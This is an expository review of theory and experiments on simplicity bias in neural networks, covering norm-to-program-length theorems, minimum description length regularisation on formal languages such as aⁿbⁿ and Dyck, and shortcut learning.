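A fixed-precision weight can store only a few bits in its value, but its position can store more. An 8 × 8 grid of weights with ten identical non-zero entries allows about 151 billion patterns, so the choice of pattern stores 37 bits, or 3.7 per non-zero weight. In a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, the positions of ten entries store about 177 bits, or nearly 18 each. Zeros add nothing to the norm, so a large grid that is mostly zeros stores a program with a low norm.

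The network also has to read the grid. Musat's design keeps two counters, one for the current row and one for the current column. The column counter advances at every repetition, and the row counter advances at the end of each row. To read an entry, the network computes

max(0, W + δr − δ)

for every row, where W is the row's entry in the current column, either 0 or δ, and r is 1 for the current row and 0 for the others. The current row gives W. Every other row gives max(0, W − δ), which is always 0. The sum over all rows is therefore the required entry. Once the network has copied the whole grid into its working memory, a fixed set of weights decodes the program and runs it.

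The grid needs about K/log₂ K non-zero entries for a program of K bits, and the rest of the network becomes negligible as K grows. However, the total approaches this estimate very slowly. For K = 2²⁰, K/log₂ K is about 52,000, but Musat's formulas give a grid with 2,622 rows and columns and about 387,000 non-zero entries. The reading circuit adds at most 29,000 weights.

At this size, the formulas use more non-zero entries than necessary. An exact count of the patterns shows that about 151,000 in the same grid would be enough. With the reading circuit, that makes about 180,000 weights, still more than three times the leading term. Even for a program of 2⁴⁰ bits, which would fill a 137-gigabyte file, the formulas require about twice as many entries as the leading term.

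The size of the step, δ, also matters, because the number of non-zero weights equals the norm only when δ = 1. If δ is 0.1, a weight of size 1 adds a hundred times as much to the squared norm as a stored entry does. The reading circuit uses up to 23,600 weights of size 1, so it alone could add as much as 2.4 million stored entries, several times as much as the stored program adds.

The theorem is therefore almost uninformative for the small tasks in grokking experiments. The rule for addition modulo 113 takes 104 bits in Python, so the leading term is about 16 non-zero weights, far fewer than the interpreter alone would need. The design is also slow, taking 6.9 million repetitions to read the grid for the 2²⁰-bit program before the program starts. Neither the norm nor Kolmogorov complexity measures running time, but a network with a fixed number of layers can't repeat a step millions of times.

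### What the theorem implies for training

The theorem makes weight decay a form of compression, at least in the limit. If the loss is the total number of bits needed for the training answers, the loss plus λ times the norm nearly equals the total that the minimum description length principle minimises, provided that λ is about log₂ C / δᵖ, where C is the smallest possible total. If C is about a million bits and δ = 1, the penalty is about 20 bits per non-zero weight. Nobody knows C in advance, but a rough estimate is enough because λ depends on C only through its logarithm.

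Musat also bounds the error rate on new data. If a network with norm N (in units of δᵖ) fits all n of its training examples, that rate is at most about (N log₂ N + cN)/n, where c is an unknown constant. The bound does not depend on the total number of weights, so it can still be useful for a huge network with a small norm. For N = 65,536, however, the first term alone exceeds 100 per cent unless there are more than a million training examples.

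These results describe the global optimum, the best setting among all possible weights and network sizes. Musat does not analyse training, so the theorem leaves open whether gradient descent gets close to that optimum. Gradient descent seems unlikely to find a program encoded in a pattern of zeros, because moving a single entry in the grid can change the whole program, so there is no obvious series of small improvements that leads to the right pattern.

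Small norms also do not explain what these networks do when their weights are random. Musat draws every weight independently from the same distribution and considers what happens as the network grows. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm practically never appear. If that number stays finite, the network almost never outputs anything, because an output requires a unit with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero connection to the output. With an expected 1,000 non-zero weights among a billion, the chance of any output is at most about 0.2 per cent. This does not rule out a bias towards short programs, since random networks with large norms might still favour them, much as random weights favour simple functions in small networks without loops.

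Making each function's probability fall exponentially with its smallest norm does not help either. The norm grows only as K/log₂ K, but there are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so beyond some complexity their number outweighs the penalty, however steep it is.

### Small circuits instead of short programs

Most networks in use have a fixed number of layers, so they are more like logic circuits than programs with loops. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) relates the weights of residual networks to the number of gates in a circuit. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its input.

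The functions in this theory have real-valued outputs, so a circuit can only approximate them. If a circuit needs cε^(−γ) gates to keep the error below ε, halving the error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ. Jacot concentrates on functions with γ > 2 and calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo". Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from random samples, and halving their error takes four times as many samples, which corresponds to γ = 2.

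When circuit size grows this quickly with accuracy, averaging functions adds comparatively little to it. Suppose that a function is the average of a million others, each with a circuit of this kind. Jacot's proof approximates the average without building all million circuits. It uses crude circuits to evaluate a large random sample of the functions, then adds corrections from smaller and smaller samples, evaluated with more and more accurate circuits.

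For γ = 4, each finer level can use an eighth as many functions as the one before but needs 16 times as many gates for each, so it needs twice as many gates in total. All the levels together therefore need less than twice as many gates as the finest one, however many functions the average contains. The random errors stay small because the corrections shrink at each level. If γ were below 2, this bound would fail, because the sampling would need more gates than approximating a single function.

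The functions with a given complexity therefore form a nearly convex set: any average of them is more complex by at most a constant factor. Convexity helps because an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum of a convex problem. Searching directly for the smallest circuit is a discrete problem, and no known method is much better than trying the circuits one by one. Jacot estimates γ ≈ 18 from how slowly the errors of language models fall as the training data grow, which would put language far inside the convex regime.

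To connect circuits with weights, Jacot needs a measure of the network's complexity. A simplified version is

R(θ) = Σ|θᵢ| × ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖.

In the measure R, each weight counts in proportion to its size and to how strongly the network's output f responds to it. If we delete weights at random, keep the important ones with higher probability and scale up those that remain, about R²/ε² connections are enough for an error of ε. A network with a small R is therefore close to a small network, which a small circuit can imitate. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated measure that also controls how errors in one layer affect later ones.

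Weight decay differs from minimising this measure because it shrinks each weight at the same relative rate, whether or not the weight affects the output. Unlike the L2 norm, R stays the same if we double the weights of one ReLU layer and halve those of the next, because the output becomes half as sensitive to the doubled weights and twice as sensitive to the halved ones. R is therefore closer to a property of the function than the L2 norm is, but ordinary training does not penalise it.

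The match with circuits is also looser than Musat's match with programs. Jacot's upper and lower bounds have a gap between them, and converting a circuit into a residual network and back can square the number of gates. Minimising the measure therefore guarantees only a circuit of at most the square of the optimal size, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Addition modulo 113 needs about a hundred gates, so the guarantee allows about 10,000. A circuit that stored all 12,769 answers would need between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of gates, so at this scale the guarantee hardly distinguishes a circuit that does the addition from one that stores the answers.

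Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only when the intermediate steps of the best circuit are very irregular. The guarantee is much better for functions composed of smooth steps. If the hardest step has ten inputs, for example, the exponent γ is 1.3 times the optimum, compared with up to twice the optimum in the general result.

The same bounds show that residual networks favour smooth functions as well as small circuits. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs very few gates, but a network can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, which increases R. This fits the experiments in which ReLU networks learned slowly varying rules and failed on others that were just as easy to program. Jacot has not proved that gradient descent finds a network with a small R, and lists such a proof as a goal for future work.

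### Short formulas in two-layer networks

The match between norm and description is exact in a much simpler network. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose inputs are bits and whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one condition. For "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0", the weights are 1 and −1, and the unit outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only if the condition holds. The second layer joins the conditions with "or".

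Such a network encodes a logical formula in its weights. Each non-zero weight in the first layer represents one mention of a variable, so the sum of squared weights equals the length of the formula. The smallest norm with which such a network can compute a function is therefore the length of the function's shortest formula of this type. For example, the parity of two bits is "x₁ and not x₂, or x₂ and not x₁", which mentions variables four times and needs a norm of 4.

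Weight decay of strength λ multiplies each function's probability under Bayesian learning by roughly e^(−λK), where K is the length of the function's shortest formula. This assumes that the smallest network for each function dominates the others. Random weights already favour short formulas, and weight decay therefore strengthens that preference.

Mingard's thesis tests this on functions of seven bits, training on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible inputs. Gradient descent does not work with weights that take only three values, so the main experiments use a sampling method that proposes random changes to the weights and usually accepts those that reduce the error or the norm. The targets include the parity of the first k bits, whose shortest formula has length k × 2^(k−1).

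Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits but did no better than chance on six or seven. Weight decay greatly improved results for up to four bits. On four-bit parity, a network with weight decay reached perfect accuracy and contained exactly the eight conditions of the shortest formula. An exhaustive search for the shortest formula consistent with the training data did only slightly better on these targets.

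Weight decay did not help with longer parities. On the parity of all seven bits, more training data even lowered test accuracy, probably because the examples most similar to a new input, those that differ from it in one bit, all have the opposite parity.

These experiments show why a program can be called short only relative to a language. The table compares how the shortest description of parity grows in each of the three languages as input bits are added. For each additional bit, the circuits use four gates in total, chosen from AND, OR and NOT.

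| Network | What a small penalty corresponds to | Parity of 7 bits | Parity of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer, fixed-precision weights | A short program | One short program | The same program |
| Residual network | A small circuit, up to squaring its size | 24 gates | 76 gates |
| Two layers, weights −1, 0 or 1 | A short logical formula | Length 448 | Length about 10.5 million |

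A small norm thus means a short description in the language the architecture provides. That language is as compact as an ordinary programming language only if the architecture can repeat its steps without limit. In the two-layer network, weight decay discourages parities of many bits, even though a very short program can compute them.

### Robust programs instead of short ones

The smallest norm describes a single weight setting and gives no information about the settings around it. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures a solution's simplicity by how many nearby settings are nearly equivalent to it. The theory deals with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight setting, so a solution with many such neighbours receives more probability than an isolated one that fits equally well.

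The theory is about the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^q, where q is the learning coefficient. (Most papers write it as λ, but here λ is the strength of weight decay.) Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss is w². The loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so q = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so q = 1/4. If the weight has no effect on the loss, q = 0.

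With n training examples, Bayesian learning in effect chooses the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + q ln n.

In classical statistical models, every parameter adds 1/2 to q, so the theory favours models with few parameters. Neural networks differ because their weights can change in many directions with little or no effect on the output. For example, if a unit never becomes active, its outgoing weights can take any value. This is called degeneracy, and a more degenerate solution has a lower q.

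A program that tolerates errors is degenerate in this way. Suppose a universal machine misreads one symbol of its program with probability e each time it reads it, where e is a parameter of the model, and the loss is the squared error in the output probabilities. If the program reads the symbol once, a misreading makes the output wrong, so the loss is e² and q = 1/2. If it reads the symbol three times and uses the majority, it fails only when at least two readings are wrong. The probability of this is about 3e², so the loss is about 9e⁴ and q = 1/4.

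With 10,000 examples, ln n is about 9.2, so the symbol adds 4.6 to the total if the program reads it once and 2.3 if it takes a majority vote. Symbols that the program never uses add nothing, so the measure still favours short programs. But it can also favour a longer program that corrects errors, if the vote lowers the total by more than its extra code adds. A measure based only on program length and running time would rank the shorter program first.

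In Musat's network, only the non-zero entries in the grid add to the norm. But the zeros carry information too, because changing even one of them to δ makes the network run the wrong program. A measure based on volume has to count all 6.9 million entries, since each must stay near its correct value. The network with the smallest norm can therefore be one that Bayesian learning would almost never select.

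Some supporters of the program-synthesis hypothesis hope that degeneracy will also explain how a continuous space of weights can contain discrete programs. When a unit becomes inactive, the network behaves like a smaller one, so a component of a program can disappear without an abrupt change in the weights. So far this only suggests where to look for a definition, and no theorem connects the learning coefficient of a trained network with the length of the program it runs.

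Watanabe's results also apply to Bayesian learning with large amounts of data, and their relation to gradient descent is still unclear. Nobody has established whether ordinary training tends to find solutions that correct their own errors. One possible sign that it does is that language models sometimes contain backup heads, which are attention heads that take over part of a task when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it.

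## Why can standard regularisation push a network away from an exact solution?

Even if small weights correspond to short programs in the limit, a weight penalty may prefer an approximate solution to an exact one on a particular task. To test this, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) built networks by hand that solve their tasks exactly in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started training from these "golden" networks and checked whether the objective (the loss plus any penalty) preserved the exact solution. Abudy (2025) justifies this test in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* by arguing that nobody can compare all possible networks, but a good objective should keep or improve one already known to be correct.

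If the search moves from the golden network to one with a better score but more errors, the golden network is not the objective's optimum, regardless of how well the search works. If the search stays at the golden network, the test is less informative, because the search may have missed a network that scores better.

### Counters and stacks

The tasks are formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. The networks are recurrent, which means they read a string one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. They use that memory to predict the next symbol.

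The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aaabbb but not aaabb. A network that counts up for each a and down for each b can predict exactly where the string ends. Dyck-1 contains all strings of balanced brackets, such as [[][]] but not [[]. For this language too, the network needs only a counter, to track the number of open brackets. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, so ([])[] belongs to it but ([)] does not. The network must store the order in which the brackets opened, which requires a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first.

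Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, built such a stack from a single number. When a bracket opens, their network multiplies the number by 3 and adds 2 for a round bracket or 1 for a square one. After `([`, the number is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the next bracket to close must be square. Closing it reduces the number to 2, so only a round bracket can close next.

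### What each objective charges for a weight

Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the penalty is the number of bits needed to write the network down. Lan's team writes each weight as a fraction. The code for a whole number has a one for each of its binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves, so 10, which is 1010 in binary, becomes 111101010. The weight 1/10 takes 13 bits: one for the sign, three for the 1 and nine for the 10. The weight 0.02234 is smaller but takes 57 bits, because as a fraction it is 1117/50000.

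| Weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Bits as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.02234 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 57 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 1.98 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 29 |
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 |

A norm penalty can spoil an exact counter, as the rows for 2 and 1.98 show. One network that Lan's team found for aⁿbⁿ uses a single unit to count. It adds 2 for every a and subtracts 1 at every step, so the count rises by 1 with each a and falls by 1 with each b. If an L2 penalty shrinks the 2 to 1.98, the count after n a's and n − 1 b's is 1 − 0.02n instead of 1. A network that signals the end of the string when the count drops below 0.5 would then do so too early whenever n is above 25. The error would not appear on training strings with up to 21 a's. Changing 2 to 1.98 reduces the L2 penalty but adds 20 bits to the description length that MDL minimises.

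Almost any L1 or L2 penalty moves the weights somewhat away from an exact solution, because little else acts on them once the network fits its data. This drift is harmless only if networks with nearby weights compute the same function.

A norm also doesn't measure how much information is stored in a weight's digits. A method that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag stores a string of bits as a base-4 fraction, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The string 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. A longer string needs more digits, but the value always stays below 1, so the extra length barely changes a norm penalty. Under the fraction code, each stored bit adds about eight bits to the code length.

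### A leaky counter beats an exact one

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, compared an exact network for aⁿbⁿ, which they call "golden", with networks found by ordinary training. They used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks in which gates control what the memory keeps. They trained LSTMs of the same size as the golden one in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the regularisation penalty and other precautions against overfitting.

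The best network, trained on strings with up to 21 a's, had learned a counter that leaks. It handled every string up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing. This error has almost no effect on the loss, because such long strings are so rare. Each further a has a probability of 0.7 in the data distribution, so only about one string in 200 billion has 73 or more a's. Any pressure towards an exact counter therefore has to come from the penalty.

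The researchers also measured the lowest score that each objective gives in the neighbourhood of each network:

| Objective (lower is better) | Near the golden network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss + L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss + L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The golden network scores best only under MDL. Choosing a smaller λ does not change this for L1 or L2. Another network, trained without early stopping, reached a loss of 0.357 by fitting chance patterns in the sample, and it too had far smaller weights than the golden network. Its loss and its penalty are therefore both lower than the golden network's, so it scores better whatever λ is.

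The golden network has such a large norm because of its gates. At each step, a gate multiplies the stored count by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the gate's input. This factor is always below 1, so the count shrinks. With x = 5 the factor is 0.9933, and after 100 steps only about half of an early count is left. The golden network uses x = 127, for which the computer rounds the factor to exactly 1.

Using 127 exaggerates the contrast, because an input of 17 would be enough in 32-bit arithmetic. Replacing 127 with 17 throughout the LSTM's gates and memory would cut their L1 norm from about 2,400 to 320 and their sum of squares from about 400,000 to 7,200. The best trained network's totals are still smaller, at about 160 and 420.

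Some of the nearby optima still performed well. The L2 optimum near the golden network predicted 99.87 per cent of the predictable symbols correctly. With L1, accuracy at the optimum was 100 per cent at λ = 0.1 but zero at λ = 1. The search covered only a random two-dimensional slice around each network, and Lan and colleagues accept that a perfect network could be the optimum of L1 or L2 elsewhere.

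### Three ways of leaving the golden network

The 2025 study covered more languages and used three kinds of search, each of which supports a different part of its claim that standard regularisation pushes networks away from perfect solutions. The results below are given as gaps, the percentage by which the test loss exceeds the lowest possible loss.

In the first setting, a genetic algorithm made random changes to the weights and architectures of a population of networks and kept those with better scores. On Dyck-2, the gap was 2.0 per cent with MDL, 16.1 per cent with L1 and 21.3 per cent with L2. But the networks selected under L1 and L2 had larger norms than the golden network. They fitted the training strings better, by enough to outweigh the higher penalty. This shows that L1 and L2 failed to prevent overfitting, not that they pushed the network away from the exact solution.

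MDL did not keep the exact Dyck-2 network either. The search started from that network, so it presumably moved away because a slightly wrong network had a shorter total description on that training set. The test strings for the Dyck languages had at most ten symbols, so a small gap is weak evidence of how a network handles long strings.

In the second setting, the genetic algorithm could change only the weights. The gaps on the simpler languages then fell to nearly zero, for example 0.1 per cent on aⁿbⁿ with L2 and 1.2 per cent on Dyck-1. With a fixed architecture, standard penalties therefore did little harm on these tasks, at least under this kind of search. Much of the damage in the first setting seems to depend on the algorithm's freedom to add parts to the network.

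The third setting used gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0001, 1,000 passes through the data and λ = 1. With L1 and L2, the networks mostly became worse at predicting even the training strings. This rules out overfitting as the main cause. The penalty shrank weights that the exact solution needed. This result is the clearest support for the claim that the penalty itself pushes networks away from the solution, but Abudy and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, and a weaker one might have had less effect.

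Gradient descent cannot minimise the length of the fraction code, because that length jumps whenever a weight changes slightly. The third setting therefore provides no evidence that MDL would do better with ordinary training. The thesis says that MDL favours perfect solutions "independently of the optimization algorithm", but the experiments support this only for genetic search, and Dyck-2 is an exception even there.

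### Finding the solution from scratch

Starting from the exact solution can reveal a bad objective, but it can't show that a search using a good objective would find that solution. The 2021 study had already addressed this by using MDL as the objective and evolving networks from random ones without hidden units. The search used a population of 125,000 networks and ran for 25,000 generations.

For aⁿbⁿ, 100 training strings were enough to find a network with perfect test accuracy. The networks were small enough for the researchers to trace every unit and prove that one network is correct for every n. They also evolved a network that adds binary numbers, trained it on the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, and proved that it adds numbers of any length.

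The best standard recurrent network for aⁿbⁿ scored 99.8 per cent, but a network that predicted everything correctly except the end of each string would get the same score, because the test strings contained about 500 a's on average. On binary addition, the best standard network reached only 79.4 per cent.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of MDL, because the evolved networks could change their structure, use step functions and assign probabilities of exactly zero, and the standard networks could do none of these. The evolutionary search is also impractical for large models, since it took thousands of generations even for tiny networks.

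The search failed on Dyck-2. The best evolved network had a description length of 148,497 bits, compared with 147,804 for an exact stack network built by hand. The exact network therefore scored better under MDL, so the objective did not cause the failure. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may be useful only when it is complete, in which case no series of small improvements leads to one.

Training can miss an exact solution because of the objective or because of the search, and the remedy depends on which is at fault. If the exact network scores worse on the objective than the one training found, as with L1 and L2 on aⁿbⁿ, a better optimiser cannot help and may find a network that makes more errors. If the exact network scores better, as with MDL on Dyck-2, the objective can stay the same, but the search has to improve.

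### How far these results reach

Ordinary training does find general solutions to some formal tasks. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) reports that a plain recurrent network reached 100 per cent accuracy on parity, modular arithmetic and following moves around a ring when tested on strings longer than those in training. The transformers in the same comparison were close to chance on parity. These three tasks need only a fixed number of memory states, however long the string is. A network can push each unit firmly towards one state or another at every step, which probably stops small errors from building up. A counter for aⁿbⁿ must store more distinct values as n grows.

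The fraction code also favours round numbers. This suits counters, whose steps are whole numbers, and stacks that multiply by 3. It suits the trigonometric rule for modular addition less well, because most sines and cosines are not simple fractions. That rule would have a short description only if rough approximations of the sines and cosines were good enough. MDL therefore depends on the choice of language, like every other measure of simplicity, and here the researchers chose a language that fits their tasks.

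### A description length for transformers

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a description length that gradient descent can follow. Each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and the training objective is

KL(q ‖ p) + the average number of bits needed for the training answers,

where q is the distribution over the network's weights and p is a reference distribution, the prior. The KL divergence measures in bits how far q departs from p.

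Suppose the prior gives probability one half to each of 1 and −1. A weight fixed at 1 then takes one bit to describe. A weight that the network never uses can keep the prior's distribution, so it needs no bits. In the full method, groups of weights share a prior made of several bell curves, and training also adjusts the prior. A network whose weights cluster around a few values therefore has a short description.

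Shaw's team proves that, as the transformer's time and memory limits grow, the minimum of this objective is at most a constant above the length of the shortest combined description of a program and the data, and that this constant does not depend on the data. The proof does not show that training gets near the minimum, so the team also tested that.

The task was parity, with 100,000 training strings of up to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40 bits. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that reads one position per layer and flips a stored bit at every 1, then compiled it into transformer weights.

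| Initial weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks answered every training question correctly. The hand-set network scores far better than the others on the new objective, so the objective identifies the general solution, but training from random weights does not find it. The weights that training found are poor even by the objective's own standard. They take 28 times as many bits as a plain list of the 100,000 training answers, which would need one bit per answer.

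Changing the optimiser did not solve the problem. Using plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam reduced the total slightly, to about 2.6 million bits. But encoding the training answers with the network took 158,000 bits, more than guessing would take, and its accuracy on longer strings was at chance.

One possible cause appeared in a much smaller network whose task was to copy four bits. Weights set by hand gave a total of 99 bits, while the best run from random weights ended at 337. In the hand-set solution, the prior has several narrow peaks around the values that the weights take. During training from random weights, the prior collapsed into a single peak, under which precise values take many bits to describe.

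Blier and Ollivier (2018) had already found, in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, that similar methods compress data surprisingly badly, even though they are designed to minimise description length. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the objectives in earlier work may have had weak guarantees or may have been hard to optimise. Their parity experiment is evidence that their own objective is hard to optimise, though they tried only a few initialisations and optimiser settings.

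### Why the theorems do not contradict the experiments

Musat's theorem linking small norms to short programs assumes fixed-precision weights, so a single weight cannot store a long string in its digits. Networks with real-valued weights can in theory compute things that no ordinary computer program can.

The right penalty strength also depends on this precision. For L2, making the grid of allowed weights 10 times finer requires a penalty 100 times as strong, so no finite strength works for continuous weights. The golden-network experiments did not restrict weights to such a grid. Gradient descent could change the weights by tiny amounts, and the genetic algorithm could change the numerator and denominator of each fraction.

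Fixed precision is somewhat realistic, since every computer rounds its numbers, and Musat cites language models that trained successfully with weights of only −1, 0 and 1. But fixed precision alone would not stop regularisation from pushing the golden LSTM away from its exact solution, because the network's gate and memory weights are already whole numbers. The theorem shows that some looped transformer computes aⁿbⁿ with a small norm, but it puts no limit on that network's size. An LSTM with three memory units has to count with its own gates, which leak unless their inputs are large.

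The analysis by Shaw's team also suggests that weight decay has some promise as a measure of program length. In one of their constructions, the prior corresponding to weight decay lengthens a program's description by only a constant factor. This requires all layers to share the same weights and the space set aside for the program to adjust to its length.

A norm penalty favours the exact solution only when other solutions that fit the training data need larger weights in the given architecture. On modular addition, weight decay helped because memorising the training answers took larger weights than implementing the rule. In the LSTM, a leaky counter also works on all the training strings and has smaller weights than the exact one, so the penalty favours the leaky counter.

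## Why does a preference for simplicity also produce shortcuts?

Many errors in larger networks arise in the same way as the leaky counter for aⁿbⁿ. A shortcut is a rule that works on most of the training data by using a feature that may not predict the answer elsewhere. For instance, an image classifier can separate swans from bears by colour, but it would then misclassify polar bears. Colour is much easier to compute than shape, so a strong simplicity bias would lead a network to this heuristic. Heuristics in a trained network are therefore not, by themselves, evidence against a simplicity bias.

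### Networks that ignore better features

Earlier work had mostly treated simplicity bias as a reason why networks generalise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) warned early on that it can also do harm. They built datasets in which each input is a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to determine the label. A single threshold on the first number separates the two classes. On each of the other numbers, the classes alternate in several bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds.

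To find out which numbers a trained network used, the team shuffled some of them across examples. Shuffling the first number made the network's predictions no better than chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained on pictures of a digit above a photograph of a car or truck also used only the digit, although one of the architectures could get 95.4 per cent right from the photographs alone.

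The bias can lower accuracy even on data similar to the training data. In another dataset, the first number gave the right label 95 per cent of the time, and the banded numbers always did. Networks that saw only the banded numbers reached 100 per cent test accuracy. Networks that also saw the first number reached about 95 per cent and ignored the other numbers, even after a search for the best learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. These networks scored 98.4 to 99.9 per cent on the training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to the shortcut instead of learning a rule that covers them.

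### The price of a shortcut

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), explains such outcomes with a two-part code, a form of minimum description length. If a model takes L bits and the labels, given the model, take c bits each on average, the total for n examples is

L + cn.

With few examples, L matters most, and with many examples, c does. If a shortcut has costs L_s and c_s, and a rule has costs L_r and c_r, the two totals are equal at

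n* = (L_r − L_s) / (c_s − c_r).

For example, a shortcut that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time might take 100 bits to describe, plus about 0.3 bits per example to correct its errors. An exact rule might take 1,000 bits and make no errors. The exact rule then gives the shorter total description only after n* = 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples. Guessing needs no model but takes one bit per example to correct, and storing the answers also takes one bit per example.

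| Examples | Guessing or storing | Shortcut | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,000 |

Without the shortcut, the rule would give the shortest description with 1,000 or more examples, but the shortcut raises that threshold to 3,000. This may be why the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored the banded numbers despite having enough examples to learn them in isolation.

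A more accurate shortcut delays the switch to the rule. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, it needs about 0.08 bits per example, and the switch happens at about 11,100 examples. If it is right for every training example, c_s equals c_r and the switch never happens.

### Testing the prediction

To apply the formula to real networks, Marty and colleagues had to estimate L. They trained a network on a few examples, had it predict the labels of the next few, added those to the training set and repeated the process. Labels take more bits to encode at first than after the network has learned the feature, and the sum of these extra bits is the estimate of L. For example, if each of the first 2,000 labels takes 0.5 extra bits, the estimate is 1,000 bits. The team did this separately for each feature, shuffling the others so that the network could learn only that one.

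The team trained networks with two hidden layers to classify whether a handwritten digit was at least 5, using datasets of many sizes. In the simplest version of the task, the digit always determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75 per cent of the time. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. The observed switch point is the dataset size at which shuffling the shapes begins to lower accuracy more than shuffling the colours.

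The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings tested. When colour matched the label less often, the switch came earlier, as the formula predicts. However, the networks switched gradually and used both features near the switch point, whereas the theory considers only models that use one or the other.

The estimate of L counts a feature as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, however long the shortest program for it is. The experiment therefore shows that we can predict how features will compete from how quickly a network learns each one alone, but not that training favours short programs. Each estimate requires training many networks from scratch, so the team tested only small networks and small images.

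Changing the architecture can also change which feature is simple. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of digits and photographs. ReLU networks relied mostly on the digits, but learned activation functions could shift the preference towards either part of the collage.

### When more data does not help

More data leads to the most accurate model for the training distribution, which may not be the model that works elsewhere. Marty and colleagues demonstrated this with a second version of their task. They divided the images into two groups and reversed the relation between colour and label in one of them, so colour was useless unless the network could identify the group. Each image had a column of pixels at its edge containing one of 50 random patterns used for that group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group and then get the label from the colour.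 The shape of the digit gave the right label only 85 per cent of the time, because the team had flipped some labels.

With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape. With more data, they learned the patterns and largely stopped using shape, even though the patterns would be useless for images from a new group. Using more patterns delayed this change. In such cases, a simplicity bias favours the more robust rule, and a smaller dataset can be better than a larger one.

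Longer training can have the same effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. The training data came from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of balls. One strategy is to memorise these urns and work out which one the draws come from. A more general strategy estimates the mixture from the draws so far, which works for any urn but is less accurate on the training urns. With an intermediate number of urns, the transformers first behaved like the general strategy and later like the memorising one. A formula that weighs accuracy against complexity, with three fitted parameters, closely predicted their outputs.

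Evidence from large image models also suggests that a simplicity bias can help. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the bias in CLIP models, which match images with text. A stronger bias was associated with better accuracy on images that differed from the training data, but with less resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to an image to cause an error.

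### Simple functions come first

The two-part code predicts which solution fits a given amount of data, but it doesn't describe how training reaches it. Separate evidence shows that gradient descent usually learns simple functions first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks during training with linear classifiers, which only add up weighted inputs. Early in training, a linear classifier accounted for almost all the information a network's answers gave about the labels. On one image task it accounted for 80 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a random classifier of the same accuracy. The networks kept this linear part even after fitting all their training data. The team used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation, so the order must come from the architecture and gradient descent.

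Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer an explanation in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A network with 100 hidden units, of which only one has non-zero weights, can compute only what a one-unit network can. Once that unit fits the data as well as a single unit can, the gradient is zero for every weight, although the network could do better by using more units. Such a point is called a saddle. In practice the other weights are tiny rather than exactly zero, so training slows near the saddle until another unit grows. The loss then drops quickly to the next plateau.

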